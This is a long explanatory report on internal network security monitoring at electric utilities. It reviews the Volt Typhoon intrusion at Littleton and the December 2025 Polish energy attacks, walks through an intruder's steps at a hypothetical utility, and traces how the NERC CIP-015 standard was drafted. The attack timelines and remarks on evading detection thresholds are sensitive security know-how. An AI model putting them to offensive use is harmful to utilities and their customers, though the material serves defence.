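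The intruders had entered through a firewall with a known flaw. Its manufacturer had released a fix in December 2022, but the contractor responsible for the firewall had not installed it by August 2023. CBS News reported that, once inside, the intruders used stolen logins and installed no malicious software.

Littleton is a useful case because it already had internal monitoring. Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, had installed sensors there in August 2023 under a government-funded programme. In its own case study, Dragos says its product confirmed that the intruders were using file sharing and remote desktop connections to move between machines close to the control equipment.

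It is less clear who noticed first. Lyons writes that Dragos spotted unusual traffic, including communications with China, but is vague about the order of events. The American Public Power Association, which helped arrange the sensors, reports that the sensors helped the utility confirm the extent of the intrusion after the FBI called. CyberInsider adds that Dragos's threat-hunting service was not yet fully connected at that point. The sensors seem to have been better at showing where the intruders had gone than at giving the first warning. That is still valuable, because a utility cannot remove intruders without knowing which machines they have reached.

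The often repeated figure of 300 days for the intrusion seems to include some time when the government was deliberately watching the intruders. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* takes the figure from Dragos, and CyberInsider dates the start to February 2023. At most 289 days passed between then and the FBI's call. Investigators then asked Littleton to leave the flaw open so that they could watch the intruders, who were gone about a week before Christmas.

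Accounts of the network's layout also conflict. MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article credits the separation of networks with protecting Littleton's control systems. Lawler described a flat network in which anyone with an administrator's password could reach everything, and Dragos listed the mixing of office and control traffic among the utility's problems. The people who ran the network and installed its sensors are better placed to know. Littleton later rebuilt the network with its main parts isolated from each other.

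The Littleton intrusion is also a reason for a utility to maintain a good perimeter and install updates, even if it assumes intruders are already inside. An ordinary firewall update would probably have kept the intruders out. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told CBS News that removing someone from a network takes much more effort than denying them access.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two combined heat and power plants. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, published unusually detailed accounts of the attacks and linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this group has links to Russia's security service, and that the companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the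 attacks, with moderate confidence, to someone else.

#### The plant where software stopped the attack

The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million people. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* places the first suspicious activity there between March and May 2025. The intruders reached the domain controller, took screenshots, and opened files on machines with "scada" in their names (SCADA is the usual term for systems like Larkfield's control server). By late July they had copied the password database. CERT Polska could not prove that the same people returned late in the year, but it thought the pattern suggested a single, patient group.

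The later intruders used VPN accounts that required no second login step. Some of their connections came through Tor, which hides a user's location. Monitoring at the network's border could have flagged these, since few employees of a heating plant have reason to log in through Tor. Once inside, the intruders used remote desktop connections just as the staff did. They also added a firewall rule that allowed traffic to one device and switched off logging for it. They gave the rule a name similar to that of an institution already in the settings.

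On 29 December they distributed a *wiper*, a program that destroys files, to the plant's computers. The antivirus software did not recognise it, but an *endpoint detection and response* product, which runs on each computer and monitors what programs do there, stopped it. The product used canary files, dummy files that trigger an alarm as soon as a program starts to change them. It halted the destruction on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running and blocked a modified version later that day.

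This is the clearest success for the assume-breach approach among these cases, but it did not come from monitoring network traffic. A network sensor might have detected the wiper reaching the computers, but probably could not have stopped it in time. The same product had also detected a likely password theft months earlier, yet intruders could still use the network in December.

Protective software installed in a server's usual operating system also has a gap, because it does not run when the server is started from a different one. The attackers started a server from a separate copy of Linux and used it to overwrite parts of the disks.

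#### The plant with a back door

The smaller plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. Its operators were having maintenance done that day, and when the steam turbine stopped, they assumed a contractor had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, and it needed more than three months to work out the attackers' route.

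CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route into the heating plant back to a wind farm. The attackers broke into the wind farm's firewall and from there into a cellular router. The router was connected to a private mobile network run by the local distribution company, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heating plant, which had a built-in modem and still used its default password. The attackers used this controller to enter the plant's control network without passing through its firewall, and they tried to log in to that firewall from inside the network.

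To prevent this kind of spread, the distribution company accepted communication with the wind farm's equipment only over a serial link, much like the one at Larkfield's south substation. The farm complied, but the router also had an ordinary network port for administration. Nobody had set rules for that port, and the attackers used it.

The timeline shows how much internal monitoring could have caught:

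- **18 to 21 December.** The attackers tried to log in to the plant's firewall from inside, and failed twice. On Sunday the 21st they scanned the network for industrial equipment and cameras.
- **22 December.** They tried to log in to two machines through remote desktop services, apparently without success.
- **25 December.** On Christmas Day they connected to three industrial controllers.
- **29 December.** They returned at about 5:30 in the morning, stopped the controllers and locked them with a password. This shut down the turbine and a water treatment system.

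The plant began recovering at around 7:30, but the attackers stayed inside until about 10:10. The operators acted quickly enough to prevent any interruption to customers.

On a Sunday, eight days before the attackers did the damage, a modem controller scanned the plant's whole network. Such traffic is highly suspicious. The plant's traffic logs recorded the attackers' activity, but nobody acted on them, so the operators got no warning. CERT Polska later used the logs to reconstruct the attack. The logs were especially important because the attackers had wrecked the controller they came through and the operators had erased others while restoring them.

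### Attacks outside the monitored zone

Internal monitoring covers a particular *trust zone*, a part of a network whose machines have similar protection and communicate with few checks. An attack that stays outside the zone will not appear in the zone's traffic, however good the sensors are.

Much of Volt Typhoon's activity took place in office networks, where it could collect passwords and diagrams of control systems, relays and switchgear before it touched a control network. Monitoring only the control network would not help until the intruders tried to enter it, possibly years later and with an administrator's password. An organisation that fully applied the "assume breach" principle would monitor the office network as well.

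The scope of a regulation can have the same effect. Littleton is not part of the bulk electric system, so the CIP standards would not have required its sensors. It got them through a programme that, according to Dragos, has awarded over $14 million to 32 utilities. Wind and solar farms like those in Poland would probably be rated low impact in the United States, if the rules covered them at all, and CIP-015-1 excludes low impact systems.

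Such limits are defensible. CERT Polska calculated that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid. The farms kept generating even after the attackers had destroyed their control equipment, and the distribution companies lost only the ability to monitor and control them remotely. A regulator with limited resources might start elsewhere. But the second heating plant was affected because someone had broken into a wind farm, so judging a site by its own importance may underestimate what an intruder can reach from it.

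The Polish router also raises the question of how a utility knows where its zones are. Suppose a contractor installs a similar router at Larkfield's south substation to make maintenance easier. The substation might then have external routable connectivity, and CIP-015-1 would apply to it. But if Larkfield's records still listed only the serial line, nobody would know to put a sensor there.

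## How monitoring inside a network works

FERC divides internal monitoring into collection, detection and analysis. During collection, equipment copies or summarises the traffic between machines. Detection software then picks out anything suspicious, and in the analysis stage a person works out what happened and decides how to respond. All three stages have to work. The smaller Polish heating plant, for example, had recorded the attackers' scan, but nobody acted on it.

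Some monitoring tools can also block traffic, but utilities usually set them only to observe. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale* (2025), a non-binding explanation of the standard, many products are passive so that they almost never disturb the equipment. Tests described in *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) illustrate the danger of blocking. The false alarms during normal operation came mainly from genuine messages that arrived more than 3 milliseconds late. With a passive system, such an alarm would waste someone's time, but a blocking system might keep a real measurement from the equipment that protects the line.

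### Collecting the traffic

Machines on a network send data in small blocks called packets, and a *switch* passes each packet to the right machine. The cheapest way to copy this traffic is usually a *mirror port*, an outlet on the switch that sends out a copy of the traffic passing through. Engineers can turn one on without interrupting traffic, but it adds to the switch's load and may lose a few packets. A *tap* is a separate device that sits on a cable and can copy every packet. Installing one usually requires an outage, and NERC warns that some manufacturers do not know what happens to the connection if their tap fails.

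NERC's drafting team worked through an example of where to collect traffic in a high impact control centre. It chose the central switch, because nearly all traffic crosses it, and the switch that connects the servers, because servers also communicate directly with each other. It added the switch next to the *jump server*, a machine remote users must go through to get in, because an intruder would probably come that way. It skipped the workstations' switch because workstations normally don't communicate with each other and already keep detailed logs. It also left out backup traffic, which is heavy but has little security value.

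This is a reasonable way to save money, but an intruder who moves from one workstation to another creates the traffic that nobody expected. In NERC's example, the utility would have to find that movement in the workstations' logs.

Larkfield's control centre is small enough that one switch connects all five machines behind the firewall. Suppose Larkfield puts one sensor on a mirror port of that switch, one next to the login server and one at the north substation. CIP-015-1 would not require the sensor next to the login server, which is outside the perimeter, but the discussion below refers to it.

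### Full copies and summaries

*Full packet capture* saves everything, including the contents of each message. A *flow record* saves only a summary of a connection, like a line on a phone bill. It lists the machines that communicated, the time, the type of connection and the amount of data they sent.

Full capture takes up far more space. Suppose a utility larger than Larkfield has internal traffic that averages 20 megabits per second:

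- **One day.** 20 megabits × 86,400 seconds = 1,728,000 megabits. There are eight bits in a byte, so this is 216,000 megabytes, or 216 GB.
- **Ninety days.** 216 GB × 90 = 19,440 GB, or about 19 TB.

If the same network makes ten million connections a day and each flow record takes 200 bytes, the records need only 2 GB a day, or 180 GB for 90 days. A few hard drives could hold the full capture from one site, so storage alone is not a good reason to avoid full capture at a single site. But a utility with fifty such sites would need almost 1,000 TB to store full captures from all of them.

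NERC considers full packet capture expensive to keep and says its value falls quickly, while flow records are cheap and stay useful for longer. A sensible compromise is to keep full capture for days or weeks, flow records for much longer, and the full traffic behind any serious alarm until the investigation ends. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* also says utilities need not retain detailed data, such as full packet capture, that is unrelated to anomalous activity.

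### Building a baseline

A *baseline* of network traffic describes what normally happens on the network. Larkfield could build one in four steps:

1. Record the traffic for several weeks, so that the record includes occasional jobs such as monthly updates.
2. List every pair of machines that communicated, with the type of message and the usual times and volumes.
3. Ask an engineer to explain each entry, and investigate any that nobody can explain.
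4. Compare new traffic with the list, and revise the list whenever the equipment or its use changes.

The finished baseline might show that the workstations send requests to the control server all day and that the server sends readings to the data archive every few seconds. The engineering laptop changes settings on the control server a few times a month, during working hours. A few times a year, the control software's vendor connects to the laptop through the login server.

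Utilities did not agree on how detailed a baseline had to be. In 2022, a group of trade associations told FERC that "baseline" could mean anything from separating false alarms from real ones to mapping every packet between every pair of machines, with very different costs. Electricity Canada, another industry group, pointed out that utilities could analyse traffic without a baseline. FERC still made baselines one of its objectives, but let NERC's drafters settle the details.

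Control networks suit this technique because their machines do the same few things every day. The survey *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) makes this point about industrial equipment generally, but adds that false alarms are hard to reduce where staff often make legitimate changes. Storms and equipment failures can also set off many alarms at once. NERC's drafters would let a utility suppress alarms during such events and during maintenance, and consider doing so a sign of a mature programme.

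That makes daily work easier, but it could help an attacker. The attackers in Poland struck during snowstorms, and one of the heating plants was under maintenance that day. It would be safer to keep recording the alarms during maintenance and have someone review them afterwards.

### Signatures and anomalies

*Signature detection* compares traffic with patterns from known attacks, as antivirus software does with files. *Anomaly detection* compares traffic with the baseline and flags anything that differs too much. According to *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), signature detection is precise for known attacks but misses new ones, which anomaly detection can find, though with more false alarms.

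At Larkfield, a signature could identify a command sequence from the malware used near Kyiv in 2016. It would not flag an intruder who logs in with a valid password and uses ordinary Windows tools, as Volt Typhoon does. Anomaly detection might flag that intruder if they open a connection between two machines that don't normally communicate.

The standard allows either method, though NERC advises utilities to check that signatures exist for the industrial protocols they use. Many utilities will probably want both. *Cyber security of OT networks* reports that in published evaluations, combined systems detected more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than either method alone.

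Larkfield can also check stored traffic against signatures. After an attack on another utility, investigators often share the internet addresses and files that the attackers used. Searching old records for these may reveal an intrusion that Larkfield's software missed at the time.

### Following an intruder through Larkfield

Suppose an intruder steals the password of a technician at Larkfield's software vendor. The vendor's account requires only a password. The intruder waits until the middle of the night, then moves towards the control server.

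| Time | What the intruder does | Sensor by the login server | Sensor in the control centre | Sensor at the north substation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Logs in to the login server as the vendor | Encrypted connection from an unfamiliar address | Nothing | Nothing |
| 02:14 | Opens a remote desktop session on the engineering laptop | Connection from the login server to the laptop | The same connection, at an unusual hour | Nothing |
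| 02:30 | Uses the laptop to look for other machines | Remote session still open | Laptop tries hundreds of addresses within a minute | Nothing |
| 02:50 | Copies files from the data archive and finds an operator's password in one | Remote session still open | Large transfer from the archive to the laptop | Nothing |
| 03:20 | Uses that password to ask the control server to open a breaker | Remote session still open | Request to open a breaker, sent by the laptop | Ordinary "open" command from the control server |

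The sensor by the login server cannot confirm whether the first login succeeded. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-007-X* (2023) explains that software has to infer this from the length of an encrypted session and the amount of data transferred. The login server's own log would show whether the login succeeded.

The firewall lets the 02:14 connection through because Larkfield allows vendor support. Dragos' *NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) points out that monitoring at the border may miss an attacker on such an authorised channel. The hour is unusual, but vendors sometimes work at night.

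The scan at 02:30 is the first event that is hard to explain as legitimate activity. Larkfield then has 50 minutes to disconnect the vendor's session before the breaker opens. That is plenty of time if someone is on duty to receive the alarm, but an analyst who reads the alarms at nine in the morning will be too late.

A flow record of the 03:20 request would show only that the laptop contacted the control server, and that connection is already in the baseline because engineers use the laptop to change settings. The sensor has to read the control system's protocol to recognise a request to open a breaker. Tim Conway, who helped write the 2016 analysis of the Ukrainian attack, told FERC that sensors would need this ability to be useful. FERC added awareness of industrial protocols to its objectives.

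### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the larger utility's software checks all ten million daily connections and wrongly flags one normal connection in 100,000. It would produce 100 false alarms a day. If each took 15 minutes, investigating them would take 25 hours, or slightly more than three people's full working days.

Suppose an intruder makes one suspicious connection that day and the software catches it. Only one of the 101 alarms is real, so an analyst who picks one at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the intruder. This happens because normal connections far outnumber malicious ones. Ignoring that imbalance when judging a detector is called the *base-rate fallacy*, which *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* traces in this field to the researcher Axelsson.

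The calculation is somewhat pessimistic. An intruder usually makes more than one suspicious connection, and several alarms about the same laptop within an hour stand out if the software groups them. False alarms also tend to share causes. If a new printer sets off forty alarms, an engineer can add the printer to the baseline and remove all forty.

Trade associations raised this problem when FERC proposed in 2024 to extend monitoring to login and badge servers outside the perimeter. They said utilities might need several tools, which would produce more false alarms and cause *alert fatigue*, where staff pay less attention to alarms because most are false. FERC replied that utilities would choose their own tools and could use baselines and alarm thresholds to get alerts only for traffic with signs of malicious intent.

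FERC is right that tuning reduces false alarms, but it does not mention in its reply that a high threshold can also miss intrusions. If Larkfield's software raises an alarm only when a machine contacts more than fifty new addresses in an hour, an intruder can avoid setting it off by contacting only five. A utility has to decide how many missed intrusions it will accept to keep the number of alarms manageable, and it cannot easily count the intrusions it misses.

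### Congestion, small networks and allowlists

The transmission company ITC's worry about network congestion has a fairly good technical answer, though FERC mostly left the matter to NERC's drafters and the utilities installing the equipment. A tap or mirror port sends its copies out through a separate connection, so they do not compete with the original messages. Congestion becomes a risk when the copies are sent to another site over a link that carries other traffic. If the north substation had 20 megabits per second of internal traffic, sending a full copy to the control centre would add that much to the link that carries breaker commands. Larkfield could avoid this by analysing the traffic at the substation and sending only the alarms. It could also send flow records, which NERC recommends for networks with little capacity, but these omit the contents of the messages.

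The objection that monitoring discourages utilities from dividing their networks is harder to answer, because NERC expects utilities to collect at least one source of data in each perimeter. The drafters let utilities choose what to collect according to risk and use simpler sources, such as firewall logs, for very small networks, which reduces the burden but still leaves some disincentive to divide.

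Idaho Power also warned that if utilities had to monitor isolated equipment, they might connect it to outside networks just to get the monitoring data out, which would give attackers a new way in. FERC cited Idaho Power's comments when it limited the requirement for medium impact systems to those that already had external routable connectivity.

ITC's suggested substitute, application whitelisting (now often called *allowlisting*), would not have stopped the intruder at Larkfield, because remote desktop and the control software were both approved programs. FERC was right that allowlisting cannot replace monitoring, but allowlisting can do things a network sensor cannot. For example, it might have prevented the wiper at the larger Polish heating plant from running.

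### What the sensors miss

Encryption limits what a sensor can detect, and NERC lists it among the known weaknesses of internal monitoring. Flow records still show when two machines communicated and how much data they sent, but not the contents. *NERC CIP‑015 in Practice #3*, by Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring products, gives the example of someone who logs in to an industrial controller and adds a user. The encrypted traffic may not show this clearly, but the controller's own log records the new user and the time. Turning off encryption to help the sensors would be a mistake, because an intruder could then also read passwords sent over the network.

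The requirement does not cover serial links or circuits that represent a measurement by the strength of an electric current. At the south substation, Larkfield's sensors could record a workstation's request for the control server to open a breaker, but not someone plugging a laptop into the controller.

Monitoring helps against intruders who erase logs. The intruder at Larkfield can delete the laptop's log, but the record of its traffic is on another machine. To protect that record, NERC suggests keeping the monitoring system on an isolated network, with separate accounts and a second login step. Separate accounts are especially important because if the monitoring server accepted the same administrator accounts as the rest of the company, someone who took over the domain controller could delete both sets of evidence.

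A utility may also delete evidence of an intrusion, because it only has to keep data about activity it has judged anomalous. If the software misses an intrusion, the utility may delete the traffic data on its ordinary schedule before anyone learns that it mattered. This is a serious problem with intruders like Volt Typhoon, who can stay in a network for years.

The monitoring system is also an attractive target. Larkfield's would hold a map of the network and possibly some unencrypted passwords. The trade associations argued that systems used only for monitoring posed less risk than those that control access, but FERC disagreed because an intruder could use what a monitoring system reveals to prepare an attack. FERC also noted that two of the three cyber incidents in NERC's 2024 report were attempts to compromise access control or monitoring systems outside the perimeter. As a precaution,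 NERC's sample design includes a *data diode*, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. With a diode between the sensors and the analysis server, an intruder who took over the server could not use that connection to reach the control network.

### How often monitoring catches intruders

There is little public evidence on how well internal monitoring works in real utilities. The sensors in Littleton helped trace an intrusion, but that is one case, and the FBI may have given the first warning. FERC relied partly on CISA's red team exercise, which cannot show how many intruders better monitoring would catch.

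Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that only 46% of the industrial environments the company assessed had adequate network monitoring. The figure measures how many organisations have monitoring equipment, which Dragos sells.

Laboratory results from 2026 are mixed. In *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) built a small electricity network with solar generation, a battery and adjustable loads, and recorded its traffic through a passive connection. They staged six kinds of attack, including false meter readings and unauthorised commands to the battery, in 30-minute runs. They then tested twelve detectors on eight system measurements and signals, such as power and battery charge, taken once a second.

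Three of the detectors flagged almost every second of the attacks, but also more than 60% of the normal seconds. The best detector with a low false-alarm rate caught 52% of the attack seconds and wrongly flagged 11% of the normal ones. At that rate, it would flag about 9,600 seconds in a full day of normal operation. Many of these would merge into longer alarms, but there would still be far too many alarms for a control room.

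*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) starts from the number of false alarms that staff could handle. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Blakely tested eleven detectors at this rate on data from a simulated chemical plant and recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium, after adding artificial attacks to both datasets.

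On the real facility's data, the best of the older statistical methods flagged essentially all the altered readings for seven of the nine kinds of attack. But for one kind, a false oscillation in the flow, detection fell from 100% in the simulation to 6% on the real data. The neural networks did much worse on the real data, never catching more than 12%. No detector in either setting caught an attacker who replaced current readings with genuine older ones. The results for the statistical methods somewhat overstate how well they would work in practice, because they use the best method for each attack, and a utility has to choose its detectors before it knows which attack is coming.

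Both studies test the last part of an attack, when the attacker is already changing measurements or commands. Sen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already stolen passwords and moved between machines. Internal monitoring should be most valuable during those earlier steps, so neither good nor poor results in these tests would show whether it would catch the scan at Larkfield.

*Sherlock* (2025), which describes a dataset for testing intrusion detection on power grids, recommends reporting the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. These measures are more useful than common summary scores, which penalise false alarms too little and can hide delays. An alarm at 03:20, for example, would have come too late to keep Larkfield's breaker closed.

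Larkfield could collect some of this evidence itself. Without warning the people who watch the alarms, an engineer could use the laptop to make a harmless connection to a machine it never normally contacts, and time how long it takes someone to call.

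## The 2023 directive and the CIP-015 standard

FERC proposed mandatory internal monitoring in January 2022 and received 22 sets of comments. Few commenters rejected the idea itself. NERC supported it, and Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had already installed such monitoring for most of its high and medium impact systems. Technology companies such as Microsoft and Nozomi Networks also wanted the rule, although some of them stood to gain customers from it. Commenters disagreed mostly about which networks to include and how quickly utilities would have to act.

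### What FERC ordered

On 19 January 2023, FERC issued Order No. 887, which directed NERC to write the requirement. FERC found that the lack of internal monitoring left a gap in the existing standards, which treated vendors and employees with authorised access as trustworthy. The gap could give an intruder more time to use stolen accounts before anyone noticed.

FERC set three security objectives for the new requirement:

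- **Baseline.** Utilities should analyse their network traffic and develop a baseline of it for security purposes.
- **Detection.** They should detect unauthorised activity, connections, devices, network protocols and software, and their monitoring should take account of industrial protocols.
- **Confidence.** They should identify anomalous activity "to a high level of confidence". This involves logging traffic, keeping logs that are detailed enough for an investigation, and making it hard for an attacker to remove evidence.

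The 2022 proposal would have required utilities to capture packets, but in the final order FERC mentioned packet capture only as one way to log traffic. Electricity Canada had suggested replacing "software" with "network communication protocols" in the detection objective, but FERC included both terms.

Microsoft wanted FERC to add an objective on trained staff and procedures for responding to alarms. FERC replied that utilities would need these anyway to achieve the other objectives. That is true, but a utility can buy sensors without hiring anyone to monitor them.

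FERC gave NERC until 10 July 2024, 15 months from the order's effective date, to submit a standard. NERC had asked FERC not to set a deadline. NERC also had to study the systems that the order left out and report within a year.

FERC told NERC to propose how much time utilities would get to comply and to explain its choice. Commenters had suggested periods of two to ten years, depending on the systems covered. Microsoft pointed out that utilities would need to install the equipment during a shutdown, which happens only every 12 to 18 months.

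### From CIP-007 to a separate standard

NERC asked for comments on the project's scope in April 2023. Its drafting team first tried to add monitoring to CIP-007, the standard on the security of individual machines. NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2023) from that December lists the new duty as Requirement R6 of CIP-007-X.

The team then concluded that the duty did not fit into any existing standard and created CIP-015, according to *CIP-015* (2024), an account by the consultancy AmpereSec. A separate standard makes sense because CIP-007 largely covers what a utility does on each machine, whereas internal monitoring examines the messages between machines. One sensor may monitor twenty machines, and recording it as a security measure on each of them would be awkward.

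The change may also have saved time. Another NERC team was revising CIP-007 and ten other standards to accommodate virtualization. NERC's board adopted both sets of standards on 9 May 2024 (NERC, *Change, Security Standards and Summer Reliability Outlook Key Topics at Board Meeting*, 2024). FERC approved CIP-015-1 in June 2025 but did not approve the virtualization standards until March 2026. If the monitoring requirements had stayed in CIP-007, they might have had to wait until then too.

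The first draft of CIP-015-1 failed its ballot in March 2024. AmpereSec reports that the draft received 48.52% approval, below the two-thirds it needed. NERC received 73 sets of comments on it, from about 102 companies.

The team published a second draft on 5 April, less than three weeks after voting closed. It drew 55 sets of comments from about 87 companies. The draft went to a final ballot at the end of the month and passed with 76.57% approval, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2024) from IESO, which runs Ontario's grid. Turnout was 93.36%. NERC filed the standard with FERC on 24 June, about two weeks before the deadline.

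The reason so many votes changed is not obvious. *FERC and NERC Strengthen CIP Standards*, by Industrial Defender, a company that sells security products to utilities, describes the changes in the second draft as "some language clarifications". The draft that failed already limited the rule to the perimeter, so that limit does not explain the change in votes.

### What CIP-015-1 requires

The final text, NERC's *CIP-015-1*, has three requirements:

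- **R1: monitor.** A utility must carry out a documented process for monitoring the networks inside its perimeters. It has to choose sources of traffic data using a "risk-based rationale", detect anomalous activity in that data, and evaluate what it detects to decide what to do.
- **R2: keep the evidence.** It must retain monitoring data about activity that it has judged anomalous.
- **R3: protect the evidence.** It must protect the data it collects and retains from unauthorised deletion or modification.

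Georgoulis's *Internal Network Security Monitoring* calls CIP-015-1 a "detective control", one that helps a utility find intruders but does not have to block them. FERC estimated that the standard would create more paperwork for about 400 of the 1,636 US entities subject to the CIP standards.

R1 would require Larkfield to explain in writing why one sensor on the control centre's central switch is enough. Larkfield would also need a method for detecting events like the scan at 02:30 and a procedure for evaluating them. This partly answers Microsoft's concern, since someone would have to deal with what the software finds. But R1 sets no time limit, and the intruder at Larkfield got from the scan to the breaker in 50 minutes.

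Unlike R1, R3 has an exception. According to the wording Texas RE quotes, the duty does not apply during "CIP Exceptional Circumstances". NERC uses this term for emergencies such as natural disasters, equipment failures and cyber incidents that require emergency assistance. A utility under attack may need its staff for more urgent work, but that is also when an intruder has the most reason to delete evidence.

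### The objectives and the text side by side

| What FERC asked for in 2023 | What CIP-015-1 requires | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline of network traffic | One or more methods of detecting anomalous activity | A baseline is optional |
| Detection of unauthorised activity, connections and devices | Monitoring of activity, including connections and devices, to detect anomalies | "Unauthorised" became "anomalous" |
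| Detection of unauthorised protocols and software | Monitoring of "network communications" | The text does not mention software |
| Awareness of industrial protocols | No specific duty | The utility chooses its tools |
| A high level of confidence in identifying anomalies | A method of evaluating anomalies | The text sets no level of confidence |
| Logging of network traffic | Data sources chosen according to risk | The utility may leave some traffic out |
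| Logs detailed enough for an investigation | Retention of data about activity judged anomalous | The utility may delete other data |
| Measures against the removal of evidence | Protection from unauthorised deletion or modification | Little, apart from the emergency exception |

The change from "unauthorised" to "anomalous" alters the meaning. An intruder who uses an operator's password during working hours is unauthorised but may not look unusual, and a storm can cause an unusual burst of legitimate traffic. The drafters had a good practical reason for the change, since a sensor can measure whether traffic is unusual but cannot identify who is at the keyboard. Still, a utility could comply fully and miss an intruder who behaves like an employee.

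The standard's statement of purpose mentions both "anomalous or unauthorized" activity. A utility cannot violate a statement of purpose, however.

Making the baseline optional has a limited effect, because a utility that uses anomaly detection needs some idea of what is normal, whether or not it calls this a baseline. The effect is greater for a utility that relies only on signatures, which could satisfy R1 without ever learning which of its machines normally communicate.

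The most serious loss between the directive and the standard is in data retention. FERC wanted logs that would support an investigation, but R2 lets a utility delete the records of any intrusion its software missed.

FERC nevertheless found in 2025 that the standard satisfied all three objectives. It even said that a utility "could" establish a baseline to reduce the amount of data it had to store and protect. FERC received five sets of comments at that stage, and none opposed approval. OpenPolicy wanted FERC to require strong encryption for the logs, but FERC declined, leaving utilities free to adopt it voluntarily.

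FERC had left the drafters room for these choices. It had asked for a flexible rule that did not favour particular technologies, and had said the standard should "address the need for" a baseline. FERC would have had more reason to object if it had said that every utility must have a baseline.

### Substations without a routable link

In 2022, FERC proposed to cover every medium impact system. Some commenters wanted to include only those in control centres. The transmission company ITC argued that monitoring would be cheaper there because control centres already had to monitor their borders. FERC refused because medium impact systems elsewhere can also affect the grid's reliability, so Larkfield's north substation is covered.

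But FERC did drop medium impact systems without external routable connectivity, such as those at Larkfield's south substation. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, argued that these systems faced minimal risk of intrusion. Trade associations added that an intruder at such a site had no path to other networks. They also said that a large company could have several hundred locations to equip, with too few qualified people to do the work.

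Idaho Power warned that utilities might add outside connections to comply, in which case the rule could make some sites less secure. Larkfield's old serial line, for example, would probably be too slow to carry much monitoring data to the analysts, so the company might install a routable link to the south substation.

Larkfield could instead keep a recorder at the substation and send someone to collect the data, or use a data diode. But a recorder that someone checks once a month would not warn of an attack in progress, and a diode would cost more than an ordinary link. Idaho Power needed to show only that some utilities would find it convenient to add risky connections, not that they would have to.

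The exemption may also encourage utilities to keep serial lines they would otherwise replace, since a new routable link would trigger the monitoring requirement. Keeping serial lines isn't necessarily bad for security, though it doesn't protect against insiders.

In theory, Idaho Power's warning also applies to high impact systems, which the rule covers even without external routable connectivity. But the company thought most of these systems already had that connectivity, so few utilities would have a reason to add it.

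### Low impact systems

FERC also asked in 2022 whether to include low impact systems. Cynalytica, which sells monitoring technology, argued that attackers could use these systems to gather intelligence, test their methods or reach other systems. Microsoft pointed to the growing number of small energy sources on the grid. The OT Coalition, an industrial cybersecurity group, suggested phasing in the requirement over about five years, starting with the larger companies.

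NERC and most utilities opposed extending the monitoring requirement to low impact systems. Utilities do not have to list these systems individually or draw perimeters around them, so an auditor would have no list of systems to check and no defined internal network to examine. Low impact systems also far outnumber high and medium impact ones, and many are in remote places with little network capacity. Consumers Energy, which supported monitoring other systems, warned that including low impact ones could divert effort from more important systems.

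FERC accepted these practical objections, but it agreed with the technology companies that low impact systems faced similar risks. It wrote that monitoring at least some of these systems might become necessary in the longer term.

NERC's required study was meant to prepare for that decision. FERC wanted NERC to count the sites without monitoring, assess the danger they posed, and look for solutions or alternatives. NERC filed the study on 18 January 2024, one day before it was due.

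The American Public Power Association (2024) and four other trade associations summarised the obstacles that NERC found. Utilities had limited budgets and difficulty obtaining the technology. They also lacked qualified people to install and run the systems, analyse the data and respond to incidents. These are good reasons to delay a requirement, but they don't show that the sites are safe without one. By November 2024, the associations reported some progress in the availability of tools.

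In March 2026, FERC also strengthened the rules for low impact systems by approving CIP-003-11, which requires utilities to verify the identity of remote users and protect their login details in transit. Utilities must also detect malicious communications to or between sites that contain low impact systems with external routable connectivity.

The monitoring required by CIP-003-11 is closer to the border monitoring that control centres already had than to CIP-015. The operator of a small wind farm would have to check for malicious messages coming in from outside, but not for unusual messages between two controllers on the site. The industry readily accepted the standard, which passed with 93.89% approval, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* for CIP-003-11.

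### The dispute over login and badge servers

In its 2023 order, FERC required monitoring throughout the "CIP-networked environment" but did not define the term. It explained only that internal monitoring takes place within a trust zone, "such as an electronic security perimeter". NERC's drafters took this to mean that monitoring could stop at the perimeter. CIP-015-1 therefore left out access control systems outside the perimeter, such as Larkfield's login server (an EACMS) and badge server (a PACS).

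In September 2024, FERC proposed to approve the standard and order NERC to extend it to these systems. FERC said it had deliberately chosen a broader term than "electronic security perimeter". But NERC's reading was understandable, since the perimeter was the example FERC had given. FERC could have prevented much of the dispute by defining the term in the 2023 order.

#### The "most critical environment"

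NERC had defended its narrower scope by saying that utilities should concentrate their limited resources on the "most critical environment", the networks inside the perimeter. When FERC proposed the extension, NERC agreed that it could bring further benefits and asked for a clearer definition. The five trade associations kept to NERC's original argument, supporting CIP-015-1 but opposing its extension.

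Besides the shortage of money and staff, they pointed out that many monitoring products specialise in industrial protocols. These products are useful next to a control server, but threats to a login server are more likely to come from ordinary office systems. Utilities might therefore have to buy and run a second set of tools.

The associations also argued that some of the monitoring would be redundant. A sensor inside the perimeter would probably capture traffic between the login server and the control network. Many utilities already monitored their office networks with tools that could cover the rest.

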